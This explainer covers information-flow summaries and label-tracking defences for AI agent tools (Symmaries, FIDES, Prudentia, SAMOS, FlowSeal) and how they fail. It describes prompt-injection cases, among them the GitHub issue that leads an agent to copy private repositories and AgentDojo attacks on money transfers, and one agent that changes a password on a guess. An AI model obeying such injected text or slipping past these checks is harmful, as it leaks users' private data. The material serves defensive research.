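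The pair now has its own summary. Its guard is the condition just derived, its read set is the file, and its write set is the new messages. A larger task can use this summary without referring to the two tools. The software can also use it to refuse the task of emailing `salaries.txt` to Dana before the assistant has opened the file. Symmaries works in a similar way inside a method, carrying the guards of the calls backwards to find what must be true at the start. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) also relies on reuse, proposing modules that package tools with models of their behaviour and guarantees for use in different agreements.

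Putting `summarise` between the two calls doesn't change the condition if the model's output gets the label of everything the model was given. This is the cautious assumption for a model call.

Sometimes the caller doesn't know which of several pieces of code will run. In Java this happens when several classes have their own version of a method. Khakpour and Berthier require the guards of all the candidates to hold, and they join the effects:

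⟨guard₁ ∧ guard₂, effect₁ ⊔ effect₂⟩

An agent's tool might similarly email a message or post it to a team channel, depending on the recipient's settings. The message has to be suitable for both. The choice can itself reveal something, so Khakpour and Berthier also add to `pc` the label of the object that determines the choice. Here, that would be the label of the recipient's settings.

The guard can also apply different rules to different arguments. Costa and colleagues describe a messaging tool for which the decision to call it and the recipient must be trusted, but the message may contain untrusted text. With such a guard, Ana's assistant could send Dana a summary that includes the supplier's figures, as long as it had decided to call the tool and chosen the recipient without reading those figures.

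### What signatures, permissions and descriptions leave out

A type signature gives the form of a call's inputs and outputs. The signature of SPARK's `Replace` mentions a string and an integer but not `Char`, although the procedure copies `Char` into the string. Signatures also don't show which input reaches which output. AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2014) has a procedure that doubles two integers, X and Y, and swaps them, so each one's final value depends only on the other's original value. A version without the swap would have the same signature but violate the flow contract. The argument schema of an MCP tool has the same limitation.

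Access permissions are closer to read and write sets. If the operating system confines `read_file` to Ana's folder, the read set can't contain anything outside it, whatever the code does. Permissions are therefore a good way to back up a summary, but they can't replace one because they don't record which file a particular result came from.

A plain-language description can in principle contain everything in a summary, but in practice it often doesn't match the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a checker based on a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with their code, and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. Most of these concerned the tool's purpose, especially descriptions that overstated what the tool could do, so undisclosed data flows are rarer than that figure suggests.

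Shi and colleagues explain their categories with examples that show how ordinary such flows can look. A weather tool also saves the city in a usage history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A tool for searching local files by name uploads the name to a remote server. Another search tool changes the permissions of the folder it searches so that every user of the computer can open it. No data moves in this last case, but more people can now read the files. A summary would have to list this as an exposure, with a guard that requires that the new readers be permitted to read them.

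Their definition is stricter about purpose than about side effects. The stated purpose must match the code, whereas for effects they require only that

actual effects ⊆ declared effects

A summary has to meet the same condition. It may list a write that never happens, but it mustn't leave out one that does.

The optional annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are easier for software to use than prose, but much less detailed than a summary. One of the MCP maintainers' questions for evaluating new annotations is whether a proposal is a hint or a contract. They consider an annotation a contract if it is useful only when true, and they think contracts belong in the part of the system that enforces rules. A summary is a contract by this test. The maintainers also quote a suggestion to mark each tool with the parts of the lethal trifecta it supplies. Those marks would flag Ana's assistant,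 but they wouldn't distinguish an email to Ben from one to Dana, because they don't record whose data it is or who receives it.

### Summaries that are too coarse or incomplete

A coarse summary is safe but blocks legitimate work. If the read set for `read_file` were Ana's whole folder, every result would carry the label {Ana, Ben}, and the assistant could never send Dana the budget. A coarse summary of one method can also make the guards on other methods too strict. When Symmaries can't finish analysing a method, it treats the method as outside code that may receive only public data. Khakpour and Berthier found that methods which called such a method, directly or through other methods, often had stricter guards than necessary.

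People tend to notice when a summary is too coarse, because a task fails or the user is asked an absurd question, and somebody can then write a better one. This is a good reason to assume the worst case when information is missing. GAAP does this for services without annotations. MCP's defaults are similar, in that a client should assume that a tool without hints modifies things, possibly destructively, and deals with outside parties. The opposite extreme is a summary with a guard that is always true, a public result and no changes to stored data. Software that lets tools without a summary run unchecked is in effect giving them this one.

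An omitted flow is more dangerous because every check can pass. Suppose `read_file` keeps a preview of the last file it opened in `recent.txt`, which carries the label {Ana, Ben, Dana}, but the write set in the tool's summary is empty. The assistant opens `salaries.txt` for a task involving Ben. In a new conversation the next day, it opens `recent.txt` and emails the preview to Dana. The guard for `send_email` holds because the label on `recent.txt` lists Dana as a permitted reader. The composed summary for reading and emailing a file is also wrong, even though the composition was correct. Khakpour and Berthier's soundness proof wouldn't prevent this if a user had supplied the faulty summary, because it assumes that user-supplied summaries are correct.

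## How are summaries obtained and checked against a tool's code?

The faulty summary of `read_file` that left out `recent.txt` passed every check because nobody had compared it with the code. Symmaries avoids such omissions in Java by deriving the summary from the code. Where that isn't possible, people use test runs, documentation, language models or hand-written annotations, all of which can miss flows. Remote tools are the hardest to check because the operator can hide the code and change it at any time.

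### Deriving a summary from code

Symmaries works on bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. Suppose a payroll tool contains a method, `record(flag, note, pay)`. If `flag` is true, the method writes `note` to a public log. It then returns `pay` in either case.

Symmaries first turns the method into a control-flow graph, which has a location for each statement and arrows to the statements that may come next. The graph tracks labels and aliasing facts but not the data. Since it doesn't contain the value of `flag`, the analysis must consider both branches. On the branch that writes to the log, `pc` includes the label of `flag`, because anyone who sees the log entry learns that `flag` was true. Symmaries leaves the labels of the arguments and the initial `pc` unspecified because they depend on the caller.

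Symmaries then marks a state as insecure if the method is about to write to a public channel while the data or `pc` is secret, or if it is about to call another method whose guard doesn't hold. To find the effect, Symmaries introduces an unknown, here `ret`, for the label that callers will give the result. Finishing the method with a result more secret than `ret` counts as insecure too.

The analysis then works backwards. Let B₀ be the set of insecure states and pre(B) the set of states that can lead into B in one step. Symmaries computes the smallest set B for which

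B = B₀ ∪ pre(B)

This always finishes, because there are only finitely many combinations of labels and aliasing facts. Any starting state outside B is safe. For `record`, using each argument's name to stand for its label, the safe starting states are those that satisfy

(pc ⊔ flag ⊔ note = ⊥) ∧ (pc ⊔ pay ⊑ ret)

The last step splits this condition into an effect and a guard. For each unknown, Symmaries picks the lowest label that the condition allows. (The highest label, ⊤, would be safe, but it would make every result secret.) The lowest choice for `ret` is pc ⊔ pay, which makes the second half of the condition true. What remains is the guard:

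guard: pc ⊔ flag ⊔ note = ⊥

effect: ret := pc ⊔ pay

A caller may therefore pass Ben's salary as `pay`, but may not pass a `flag` that depends on it. If a method has several unknowns, it can have several valid summaries, depending on the order in which Symmaries settles them. Khakpour and Berthier fix the order in advance so that the tool always produces the same summary for a given method.

Symmaries can usually analyse the methods that a method calls before the method itself. This doesn't work for recursive methods, which call themselves directly or through others. It starts by giving each of these the most permissive summary possible, with a guard that is always true, a public result and no changes to stored objects. It then recomputes each summary from the current versions of the others until nothing changes. The process ends because the guards can only get stricter each round and there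 are finitely many possible guards. The intermediate summaries aren't safe to use, since some may still be too permissive.

### What the soundness proof covers

Khakpour and Berthier prove that if a method runs from two starting states that agree on all public data and both satisfy its guard, the two runs produce the same sequence of public outputs, or one sequence is the beginning of the other. Because the second case is allowed, this is termination-insensitive noninterference. The proof also covers flows through aliased objects.

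The theorem has several preconditions, though. Symmaries doesn't support concurrency, reflection (code that inspects or selects other code while running) or native code, which runs outside the Java system. Users have to supply summaries for methods that depend on these, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in those summaries. Users also list the sinks, the operations that send data out. If the list omits a network call, the analysis won't treat data sent through that call as exposed. The theorem also covers only the algorithm, so a bug in the 18,000 lines of code that implement it could still produce a wrong summary.

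### Results on Java code

Khakpour and Berthier tested Symmaries on 2,502 methods from the standard Java library, most of which handle input, output and data collections. They used two models of how stored objects relate to one another, and the finer one distinguishes between an object's fields.

| Model of stored objects | Methods skipped | Guards stricter than necessary | Precise guards | Precise guards, leaving out skipped methods and their callers |
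| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finer | 258 | 414 | 83.5% | 99% |
| Coarser | 1 | 37 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

A guard is "precise" here if it isn't needlessly strict. If a method can't reach a sink, its guard should always be true. The researchers checked the other methods by hand. The measure doesn't count missed flows, so a tool that declared every method safe to call would score 100%. The evidence against missed flows is the proof.

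Surprisingly, the finer model did worse. It needs more variables, so the analysis runs out of time or memory more often and has to approximate more. The finer model should mainly improve the accuracy of aliasing facts, which the researchers didn't score.

The researchers also ran the coarser model on eight open-source projects with about 35,000 methods in total. Symmaries produced summaries for 99.99% of the methods on a desktop computer, taking between 5 seconds and 25 minutes of processing time per project. This shows that the method scales, but the researchers didn't check the precision of these guards, which would have meant reading thousands of methods.

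Only about 650 of the 35,000 methods had a guard that wasn't always true. One project, AWS Secrets Manager, had none in its 3,970 methods, even though it exists to handle passwords and keys. A guard can only arise if a method reaches a sink, so the zero could be due to the list of sinks as much as to the code. This is a good reason to check that list before using such summaries for an agent's tools.

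### When the analysis gives up

Symmaries skips a method if analyzing it exceeds a time or memory limit, which was five minutes and 8 GB for the eight projects. It then uses a pessimistic summary that requires both `pc` and the data to be public, since it has no basis for a more lenient one.

Skipped methods also make their callers' guards stricter. If `make_report` passes its argument to a skipped method, `format_table`, then the guard for `make_report` also requires public data, even if neither method sends anything out. With the finer model, leaving out the skipped methods and everything that depends on them raises precision from 83.5% to 99%, so a good hand-written summary for one widely used method could relax many guards.

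Khakpour and Berthier's pessimistic default still assumes that a skipped method is itself secure, and restricts only what callers give it. A method that opens `salaries.txt` on its own and posts the contents online would satisfy the pessimistic guard, because its caller passed it nothing secret. This assumption may be reasonable for library code, but an agent's tool often has its own access to files or accounts, so the default should also assume that the tool may read and release anything it can reach.

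For the library methods that Symmaries couldn't handle, the researchers wrote summaries semi-manually from the documentation and source code. They also had an AI system draft summaries, then checked and corrected the drafts, which "contained several mistakes".

### Test runs and documentation

People inferred data-flow specifications from other evidence long before agents existed, in work that Khakpour and Berthier review. Merlin (2009) inferred probabilistically which methods are sources of untrusted data, which are sinks, and which make data safe. In 2014, Clapp and colleagues extracted flows through libraries from recorded executions. StubDroid (2016) analysed the Android framework's code to produce summaries that another tool could reuse when checking apps. In 2020, Staicu and colleagues used tests and label tracking to find flows through JavaScript libraries, and in 2024 DocFlow extracted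 specifications from documentation. Khakpour and Berthier consider all of these unsound, meaning they can miss real flows. StubDroid, for example, ignores implicit flows.

Test runs can show that a flow exists but can't rule one out. If a tool uploads its input to an error-reporting service only when it crashes, a hundred successful runs won't reveal the upload. Comparing runs on different secret inputs can also expose some implicit flows, and is one of the few options when the callee is a learned model.

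Tools can be hard to run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that researchers can't simply launch most published MCP servers. The largest project of this kind, MCPZoo, had AI agents repair 64,611 collected servers and could then run and analyse 37,288 of them. Results from these servers may not apply to the others, and a repaired server might behave differently from the original.

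Documentation is available more often, but it contains only what a developer chose to mention. Shi and colleagues note that descriptions can become inaccurate without bad intent, for example when a developer adds a feature and forgets to update the text. A summary based on such a description would also leave out the feature. Documentation is probably most useful for drafting a summary that somebody then compares with the code.

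### Language models as authors and checkers

A language model can read documentation and code together, and can try to analyze code that formal analysis doesn't support. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) measured how well this works for a simpler task than writing full summaries. Their tool, Origin, helps an analyst trace an attack on an agent application back to the call that let the malicious data in. This requires identifying which functions access external information, such as web pages and model responses, and which access information the application keeps, such as its chat history.

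For each function, the researchers gave a model the relevant code, results from a program analysis, and rules with examples. The model had to classify every call in the function, cite supporting lines of code, and answer "unresolved" if it lacked evidence. It reached a decision on 81% of 2,719 functions in five applications. Among the decided functions with a known correct answer, it missed none that needed a mark for external or internal access.

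The model marked too many functions. Its false-positive rates were only 4.19% for external access and 0.78% for internal access, but few functions needed a mark. These rates imply that about 88 of its 200 external marks and about 17 of its 37 internal marks were wrong. Extra flows in a summary are safer than missing ones, but someone would still have to review the marks and deal with the 504 unresolved functions.

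Whether a mark is correct also depends on what the marks are for. In one example, a coding assistant called aider contacts a public package index to check for a newer version of itself. The model marked this as external access, which Cai and colleagues count as a mistake because the version number isn't information for the user's task. But a summary of exposure should include the contact, because the index's operator can see the request.

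In a test of human review, four people classified functions for ten minutes with the model's report and ten minutes without it. All four were faster and more accurate with the report, scoring between 89% and 100%. With so few participants, the test is weak evidence about the size of the benefit, but it suggests that reviewers don't catch everything even with the report.

Models can also check an existing description against code. The checker that Shi and colleagues built first collects the tool's main function, the helper functions it can reach, and any sensitive operations. It then asks a model whether the description and code agree, and separately whether they conflict. The wording matters because a model asked to confirm agreement may overlook a small discrepancy, while one asked to find conflicts may treat ordinary code as malicious. If the answers differ, a third prompt asks a model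 to weigh the reasons for each. The same method could work for summaries, which would be easier to check than prose because they contain definite claims about reads, writes and recipients. But agreement between two answers from a model is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### Missing summaries in existing tools

Cai and colleagues also tested three established code analysers on eight attacks against agent applications. They gave each analyser the correct start and end of the malicious data's path, so it only had to connect the two. CodeQL and Joern failed on all eight. Pysa, which had to meet a looser standard, succeeded on one.

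Missing summaries were one of the causes. In one attack on Quivr, a chat assistant, the stored conversation contained the malicious text. The application sent the conversation to a language model, saved the model's answer in a database, and built its reply from the record that the database returned. After the researchers specified where the stored messages entered the program, CodeQL tracked them only as far as the model call, because it had no summary connecting the model's input to its output. When they added one, CodeQL tracked the data into the database but stopped there, because no summary connected the inserted record to the returned one. With a second summary, it could track the data into the reply.

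Both summaries are simple, specifying only that the output may contain the input. The problem was that CodeQL assumed no data flowed where a summary was missing. This is a defensible way to limit false alarms in a tool that reports possible bugs to programmers. In software that decides whether an agent may send an email, the same default would allow Ben's salary to be sent once it had passed through a library without a summary.

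Passing labels from a call's arguments to its result is safer but still not enough. Pysa does this when it can't tell which function a program will call. In an attack on GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, the relevant function took no explicit arguments and fetched a web page. Pysa therefore had no label to pass on and treated the page's text as harmless. A default for unknown tools has to cover any data the tool might read, as well as what the agent gives it.

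### Annotations written by people

Some agent systems rely on people to write the summaries. Stanley and colleagues want GAAP's annotations to become a public library that volunteers write and others can inspect, and they have so far written them for ten MCP servers. Sharing makes sense because thousands of users may need the same summary of a popular email server. But one mistake could then affect all of them, so the library would need a record of who checked each annotation and against which version of the code.

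*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway between agents and MCP servers. A tool's developer or the person deploying it marks the tool's sources and destinations as high or low confidentiality. This is quick, but one mark per tool often isn't enough, because a tool like `get_file_contents` may read both public and private code repositories. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to return a label with each result, or splitting it into separate tools for public and private files. SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly, and Ntousakis leaves inferring the marks automatically to future work.

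A second set of annotations in SAMOS lists the resources a tool needs, such as particular folders, network addresses or programs. Whoever deploys the tool can turn these into restrictions on the container it runs in. If the annotation for `read_file` lists no network access and the container blocks the network, the tool can't upload a file even if its code tries to. The restrictions enforce part of the summary without anyone reading the code, but they can't distinguish flows between the resources that the tool may use.

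### Hidden and changing code

For a remote tool, the agent's side often has only what the server sends. This can include the optional hints defined by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. The protocol's maintainers recount that when its designers discussed the hints, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. They add that in practice most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults for missing hints.

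Relying on trusted operators guards against deliberately false descriptions, but not against mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that about one tool in ten didn't match its description, counting mismatches whether or not they were intentional. The problems were concentrated in a small share of servers, so a typical server may be better than the average suggests. The study compared code with names, argument schemas and prose descriptions, so it doesn't give an error rate for `readOnlyHint` or the other hints. It also required access to the code, so it left out servers whose operators keep their code private.

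More detailed hints may come. In March 2026 the maintainers listed five open proposals, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. A tool definition can already carry custom fields under a key called `_meta`. An organisation that runs both the server and the client could use these fields to deliver full summaries, but other clients would ignore them.

Even a correct summary can become outdated. The current Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that offers change notices should send them to subscribed clients, though this isn't strictly required, and the notices cover changes to the list. An operator can start storing every argument a tool receives without changing the tool's name, description or schema, so a client that compares the definition with a saved copy would see no difference. The protocol version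 released in July 2026 also lets any request go to any copy of a server, as the Model Context Protocol announcement explains, so two successive calls during an update might run different code.

Ana can avoid most of this for tools on her own computer by installing a fixed version, having someone derive or check its summary, and doing so again before each update. With a remote tool, she can't confirm that the operator runs the code it publishes.

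She can instead use a summary that is true no matter what the code does. Its guard requires that the operator be allowed to read everything in the call and, if implicit flows matter, everything that influenced the decision to make the call. Its effect labels the result as untrusted and makes it as restricted as the most restricted data the operator might hold about her. Stanley and colleagues take a similar approach to confidentiality. They treat responses from a service without annotations as private, even if the agent has never sent it anything, because the service may have received data directly from the user or from another company.

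This summary covers what Ana sends, but many remote tools also act on an account elsewhere, where the credentials she supplies limit what they can do. Ntousakis notes that a GitHub server can reach every repository the user's key permits. If Ana creates a key that can read one repository and change nothing, the server can't use that key to read her other repositories or change any repository, even if its operator rewrites the code.

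## How is a running agent checked against the summaries?

A correct summary protects people only when software applies it to an agent's calls. FIDES does this inside the agent loop, after the model requests a call and before the call runs. The check can also run at a gateway between the agent and its tools. A third option is to examine the contents of outgoing messages instead of tracking where their data came from.

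### Label tracking in the agent loop

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues attach a label to every message in the conversation. By default, the system message and the user's request are trusted and public. Tools label their own results and can give each field a separate label, so an email's sender might be trusted while its body is untrusted. In the simplest version of the design, one turn of the loop works like this:

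1. The software sends the conversation to the model. The model's response gets the join of the labels of everything the model received.
2. If the response requests a tool call, the decision to call the tool and each argument get the response's label.
3. The software checks these labels against the policy for the tool, and stops the call if the check fails.
4. If the check passes, the software runs the tool. It then joins the labels of the decision, the arguments and the tool's read set, and gives the resulting label to the tool's output and to everything in the write set.
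5. The output enters the conversation, and the label of the whole context becomes at least as restrictive as the output's label.

The model takes no part in steps 3 and 4, so it can't skip them, whatever text it has read.

Labels on stored data also have to persist after the session ends, as they do in GAAP. Otherwise, data that an agent saves to its memory, such as the confidential revenue forecast in one of the *Ghost in the Agent* test cases, will have no label when a later session retrieves it.

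Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 3. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data.

The check in step 3 runs before step 4 adds the labels of the read set, so it misses the leak described earlier, in which a single tool reads a file and emails it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that closes this gap. It first adds the label of the reads listed in the tool's summary, then checks the label that the call would produce. It also checks what the tool returned before adding it to the context. This later check can't undo an email that has already been sent, so a tool that reads more than its summary lists can still leak data.

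### Ana's email with both files in the context

Suppose Ana's assistant opens both files, and `budget.txt` contains the supplier's figures. As before, the assistant's context then carries the label ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted). Any email it writes gets the same label, so the software blocks any email to Dana.

It would also refuse a summary of the budget alone, because the model would write that summary after reading the salaries. Opening more files can't help, since joins never make a label less restrictive. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that in their own system, if a call fails because of its recipients or its trust level, no further reading can make it pass. Somebody has to approve the release, or an authorised tool has to remove the private data. The assistant could also have avoided the refusal by keeping the salaries out of its context.

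### Hiding data in variables

FIDES can store a tool's output in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use the name as an argument in later calls, and the software substitutes the actual text just before the tool runs. If a task requires reading the text, such as summarising it, the planner can pass the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides only data that would make the context label more restrictive.

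Ana's `summarise` tool can serve as the quarantined model. The same task then looks like this:

| Call | What the planner sees | Label of the hidden text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_file` on `budget.txt` | `#budget` | ({Ana, Ben, Dana}, untrusted) |
| `read_file` on `salaries.txt` | `#salaries` | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) |
| `summarise` on `#budget` | `#summary` | ({Ana, Ben, Dana}, untrusted) |

The planner then issues a call to email `#summary` to Dana. Dana is allowed to read the summary, so the email passes the policy on outgoing data, even though the assistant has opened `salaries.txt`. The decision to send the email and Dana's address both came from Ana's request, so the call also passes the messaging rule described earlier, which allows untrusted text only in the body. A rule that required a trusted body would block the call.

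Hiding helps because it gives each step a known list of inputs. Here, `summarise` received only the budget. The software still treats everything the quarantined model read as something that could have affected the summary, but hiding leaves the model much less to read.

It also keeps injected instructions away from the planner. If the supplier's text contains a request for `salaries.txt`, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't open files or send email. The text can still damage the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that contains an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

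If the planner mistakenly passes both variables to `summarise`, the summary's label becomes ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted) and the policy on outgoing data blocks the email to Dana. But in their experiments, Costa and colleagues used a more permissive rule for `send_email`, a form of robust declassification that also allows any release the agent decides on in a trusted context. When FIDES hides both files, the planner's context stays trusted, so this rule would let the mistaken email through. Without hiding, the supplier's text would have made the context untrusted and the rule would have blocked the email. Under this rule, then, hiding can weaken protection against accidents even though it improves protection against attacks, so Ana would be better off without the exception for trusted contexts. Microsoft published a sample policy for posting to Teams channels that makes the same exception.

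### Tasks that hiding cannot serve

Hiding works when the planner can choose its calls without knowing what the data says. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the datastore is d, and let D be the set of possible starting datastores. The task is data independent if

⋂ {⟦t⟧(d) : d ∈ D} ≠ ∅

In other words, at least one sequence of calls works whatever the datastore contains. Emailing Dana a summary of the budget qualifies, because the calls refer to `#budget` and `#summary` regardless of what's in the file. "If the budget is over the limit, tell Dana; otherwise tell Ben" doesn't qualify, because the recipient depends on the file.

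For a task like this, the planner can open the variable, but the variable's label then applies to the context and restricts later calls. It can also get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and open only that, under a policy that allows the small amount of information in the answer. This might be enough to choose between Dana and Ben, but not for "do what the supplier asks in this file", where the planner needs the instructions themselves.

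Many data-independent tasks still need a quarantined model to read or summarise text. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that passing variables between tools was enough for 47.5% of the office tasks, about 19% of the banking and Slack tasks, and none of the travel tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, using injected text from an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. They gave a data field an untrusted integrity label if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore cover every attack in the test, but nobody could guarantee that coverage for a real inbox.

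In their May 2025 tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected basic planner. Hiding data without policy checks reduced this to 21, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded, whether or not the planner also hid data.

These counts leave out some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks. In some, the agent requested a forbidden call but the policy blocked it. In others, the policy allowed the action because it was harmless, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. The counts also exclude attacks that only changed the agent's reply, for example by adding an enthusiastic hotel recommendation. FIDES isn't designed to prevent these attacks, though they could mislead a user.

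The checks prevent the attacks, then, and hiding is there to recover some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. The table shows how many tasks each design completed when there was no attack, giving equal weight to the four environments:

| Design | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic planner, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Hiding, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| Basic planner with checks | 42% | 44% |
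| Hiding with checks | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with checks when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model. But it completes 34 points fewer than an unprotected planner with GPT-4o, and 23 points fewer with o1.

Most of GPT-4o's loss came from hiding data in variables, because the model confused variable names or didn't use the quarantined model consistently. o1 lost only about 6 points this way and another 17 to the policy checks. A better model can therefore recover much of the loss from hiding but less of the loss from the checks. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

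Hiding data can also lead a planner to guess. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, decided that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the change violated no policy, but the agent had made a consequential decision without seeing the descriptions, which were the most relevant evidence.

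For Ana, the biggest limitation is that the tests hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was private. The results are therefore good evidence about prompt injection, but they don't show how well a planner performs when its user's confidential files are hidden from it.

### Measuring and reducing interruptions

Software that refuses a call can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparing agents by completed tasks is therefore unfair to designs like FIDES. An unprotected agent may complete 84% of its tasks on a benchmark, but in practice its user would often have to approve every consequential call.

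They propose two measures. The first is the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than k approvals. If run i is the agent's attempt at task i, and v(i) is the number of calls in that run that need approval, then for n tasks

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(i) ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 counts only tasks the agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate if a person approves everything. The other measure is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

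The researchers also built Prudentia, a planner based on FIDES that receives the policy for each tool and the label of its own context. FIDES's planner isn't given information about which calls the software will refuse, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then get stuck. Prudentia is instructed to explain why it needs a variable's contents before opening the variable. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

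These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

| Planner | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

This is a large improvement, and it didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. But with GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES. It completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8. Planning around the policies seems to require a fairly capable model. In the GPT-4o tests, Prudentia also cost at least about twice as much as FIDES, at 4 to 6 cents per task depending on the environment, though Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

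The approval counts cover only completed tasks, so an agent that fails at tasks that would have needed approvals gets a lower count. This probably explains part of FIDES's low count with GPT-4o, where it completed only 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals. The researchers also used the permissive rule for outgoing data, so an accidental release from a trusted context doesn't count as an interruption. Ana might see more requests under the strict rule.

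Endorsement saves time, but each answer has greater consequences. If Ana endorses a to-do list without noticing an injected item, the agent can act on that item without asking again. Prudentia has no similar option for releasing private data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, and they think approving individual calls handles this better.

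The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses a browser to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia needed no approvals with any of the four models tested, and no attacks succeeded. The tasks are data independent, so the planner never needed to open the untrusted text.

### Checking at a gateway

FIDES and Prudentia require changes to the agent, which users of a closed product can't make. They can use a gateway instead if the product can connect to MCP servers. The user lists the gateway in the agent's configuration in place of the servers, and the gateway forwards the calls it permits.

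SAMOS, the gateway Ntousakis describes, keeps one confidentiality level for each session and updates it from the marks on the tools. Ntousakis demonstrates SAMOS on the GitHub attack, in which an issue in a public repository tells the agent to copy data from private ones. When the agent reads the public issue, the session's level becomes low. When the agent then follows the injected instruction and tries to read a private repository, SAMOS blocks the read.

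FIDES would normally allow this read and block the later attempt to publish the data. Blocking the read keeps the private data out of the model's context, but it also blocks legitimate work. A developer who asks the agent to investigate a public bug report might want it to consult private code and reply only to the developer. If SAMOS treated `budget.txt` as low and `salaries.txt` as high, the assistant couldn't read the budget and then the salaries to prepare a report for Ben. Ntousakis suggests that future agents could use separate sessions for data at different levels. The thesis has one worked case and no benchmark, so it doesn't show how many ordinary tasks SAMOS would block.

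A gateway also has less information than software inside the agent. It receives each call's arguments and results, but no record of which results the model used to write an argument. Unless the agent passes hidden data by name, the gateway has to treat the next call as influenced by everything read in the session. It also misses any action that doesn't go through it, such as a shell command that a coding agent runs with its own built-in tool.

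Microsoft's prototype combines the two approaches. Servers attach labels to their results, and the agent's own software tracks those labels and checks the policies. For servers that don't provide labels, a gateway adds them. Someone has to give each tool on such a server a description of its output, a function that works out the output's labels from the arguments, and a policy. The function roughly corresponds to a summary's effect, and the policy to its guard. The policy can allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person. If nobody has written a policy, Microsoft suggests falling back on MCP's hints, which works only if the hints are true. For example, a read-only tool that contacts outside parties could be limited to public arguments, which would stop the weather tool from receiving a private location.

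Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, but it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own server.

### Checking outgoing content against private records

Label tracking blocks a harmless note about office rent if the model has seen the salaries. Software could avoid this by comparing the note with the salary data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FlowSeal that does this.

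Before the agent starts, the user or an automated process registers private records, each with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. Code outside the agent then intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, a separate language model checks whether the proposed message reveals anything from the private records. This model doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so a persuasive request to the agent doesn't reach it directly.

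Shim and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, which they wrongly believe leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, ordinary code checks the policy before every tool call. The model chooses which variables to open, but it can't change their labels or skip the check. Shim and colleagues could fairly make a narrower criticism, that the permissive email rule relies on the model's judgement whenever the context is trusted. They didn't include FIDES in their experiments, so their results don't show which system protects private data better.

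In simulated conversations with people trying to extract private records, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items, depending on the attack. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. These results depend mostly on the separate model's judgement. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. Replacing it with a rule that allowed every such message raised the leak rate in one attack from 0.5% to 24.9%.

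It is less clear whether FlowSeal catches paraphrased data. The separate model is instructed to block paraphrases and summaries as well as copies, and it should catch some that an exact-word search would miss. But Shim and colleagues identify paraphrase as its main failure, especially when a sensitive value is reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. They don't report a separate leak rate for paraphrases. They found no leaks when they tested FlowSeal with real Gmail and Notion accounts, but that test counted only facts that appeared word for word.

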